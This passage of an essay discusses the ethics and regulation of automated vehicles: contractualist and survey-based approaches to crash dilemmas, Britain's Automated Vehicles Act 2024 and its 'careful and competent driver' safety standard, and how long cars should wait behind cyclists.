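One way to apply the contractualist view is to consider what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the crash they would be. In one study, participants choosing between an infant who would live to 40 and one who would live to 41 tended to prefer a coin toss, but they favoured the longer life when the gap was large. Some researchers therefore think a car might consider large differences in age and ignore small ones. German law would not let a car consider age differences of any size.

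CREP gives clear reasons for ignoring some popular views, which a vote can't do. But the philosophers apply its first step too leniently. They think the survey's answers are robust because people responded the same way to pictures and text. Yet most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment for young and old when they had that option. A preference that depends so much on the available answers should have failed the screening, or at least prompted another survey.

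The result of the second step, like that of Kuilman's parliament, depends on how the theories are counted. The philosophers compare the public's preferences with three theories, and two of the three support saving more people. If they had included two kinds of deontology that both opposed it, the result would have been a tie. They say that deliberators should use the theories that moral philosophers take seriously, which helps, but moral philosophers don't agree on how to count those either. They also admit that they have no ready recipe for cases where some theories support a popular view and others oppose it, which include many of the cases people argue about.

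The procedure would probably work better on everyday risk choices than on crash dilemmas, because a jury would soon find out if it had made a mistake. A citizens' jury could recommend how much room cars should leave cyclists, then revise the figure after seeing how the cars behaved for a year. Savulescu and colleagues similarly think it is crucial to collect data on what such cars do and check whether it makes ethical sense.

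### Laws that name no theory

Lawmakers often write rules without deciding which moral theory is right. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the transport secretary will apply this test with the help of a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make Britain's roads safer.

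The statement of safety principles is still a draft in late 2026. The government proposed ten principles in June and took comments until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, lists the five themes behind them: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that a final version should go to Parliament in 2027, depending on the consultation's outcome.

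People with very different moral theories can accept the "careful and competent" standard. Utilitarians can support it because careful driving prevents injuries, deontologists because it respects other people's claims, and virtue ethicists because it more or less describes a good driver. It is also familiar, since it is already the legal standard for human drivers in Britain. For its study *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the Department for Transport used deliberative methods to ask members of the public what they take the standard to mean.

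The "careful and competent driver" standard also rules some things out. A company would have trouble calling its cars careful if they squeezed past cyclists to save a few seconds. But a driver who meets the standard might pass wide or might wait, and the standard doesn't specify how long she would wait before passing. It gives even less guidance in a crash dilemma, because nobody has a settled idea of what a competent driver does when she has half a second to choose between hitting a child and hitting an adult.

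A court can decide after the event what "careful" required of a human driver, but engineers need a standard they can test beforehand. The guidance for UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, provides one by modelling an attentive driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge that a car cutting in is a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. This model helps determine which collisions the system has to avoid. The British consultation document, *Automated Vehicles*, also covers a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems.

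Reaction times are easy to settle because researchers can measure them. Researchers could also measure how long drivers wait behind cyclists, but an average would include drivers who pass too closely. Averaging only the careful drivers would require someone to decide who is careful.

A fleet could meet Britain's second aim, safer roads overall, even if it injured slightly more cyclists. The first aim may prevent this if regulators assess harm to cyclists separately. The theme of interaction with other road users gives them a reason to do so.

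So the Act deals with part of the argument from disagreement, because voters who dislike the principles can object to them and an elected parliament will decide whether to approve them. But those principles are general, and somebody at each company will still choose how long its cars wait behind a cyclist. BIBA notes that the principles will also guide the monitoring of cars after authorisation. Regulators could use that monitoring to make each company publish how long its cars wait and how much room they leave. A cyclist who thinks the figures are wrong could then at least complain to someone who can change them.
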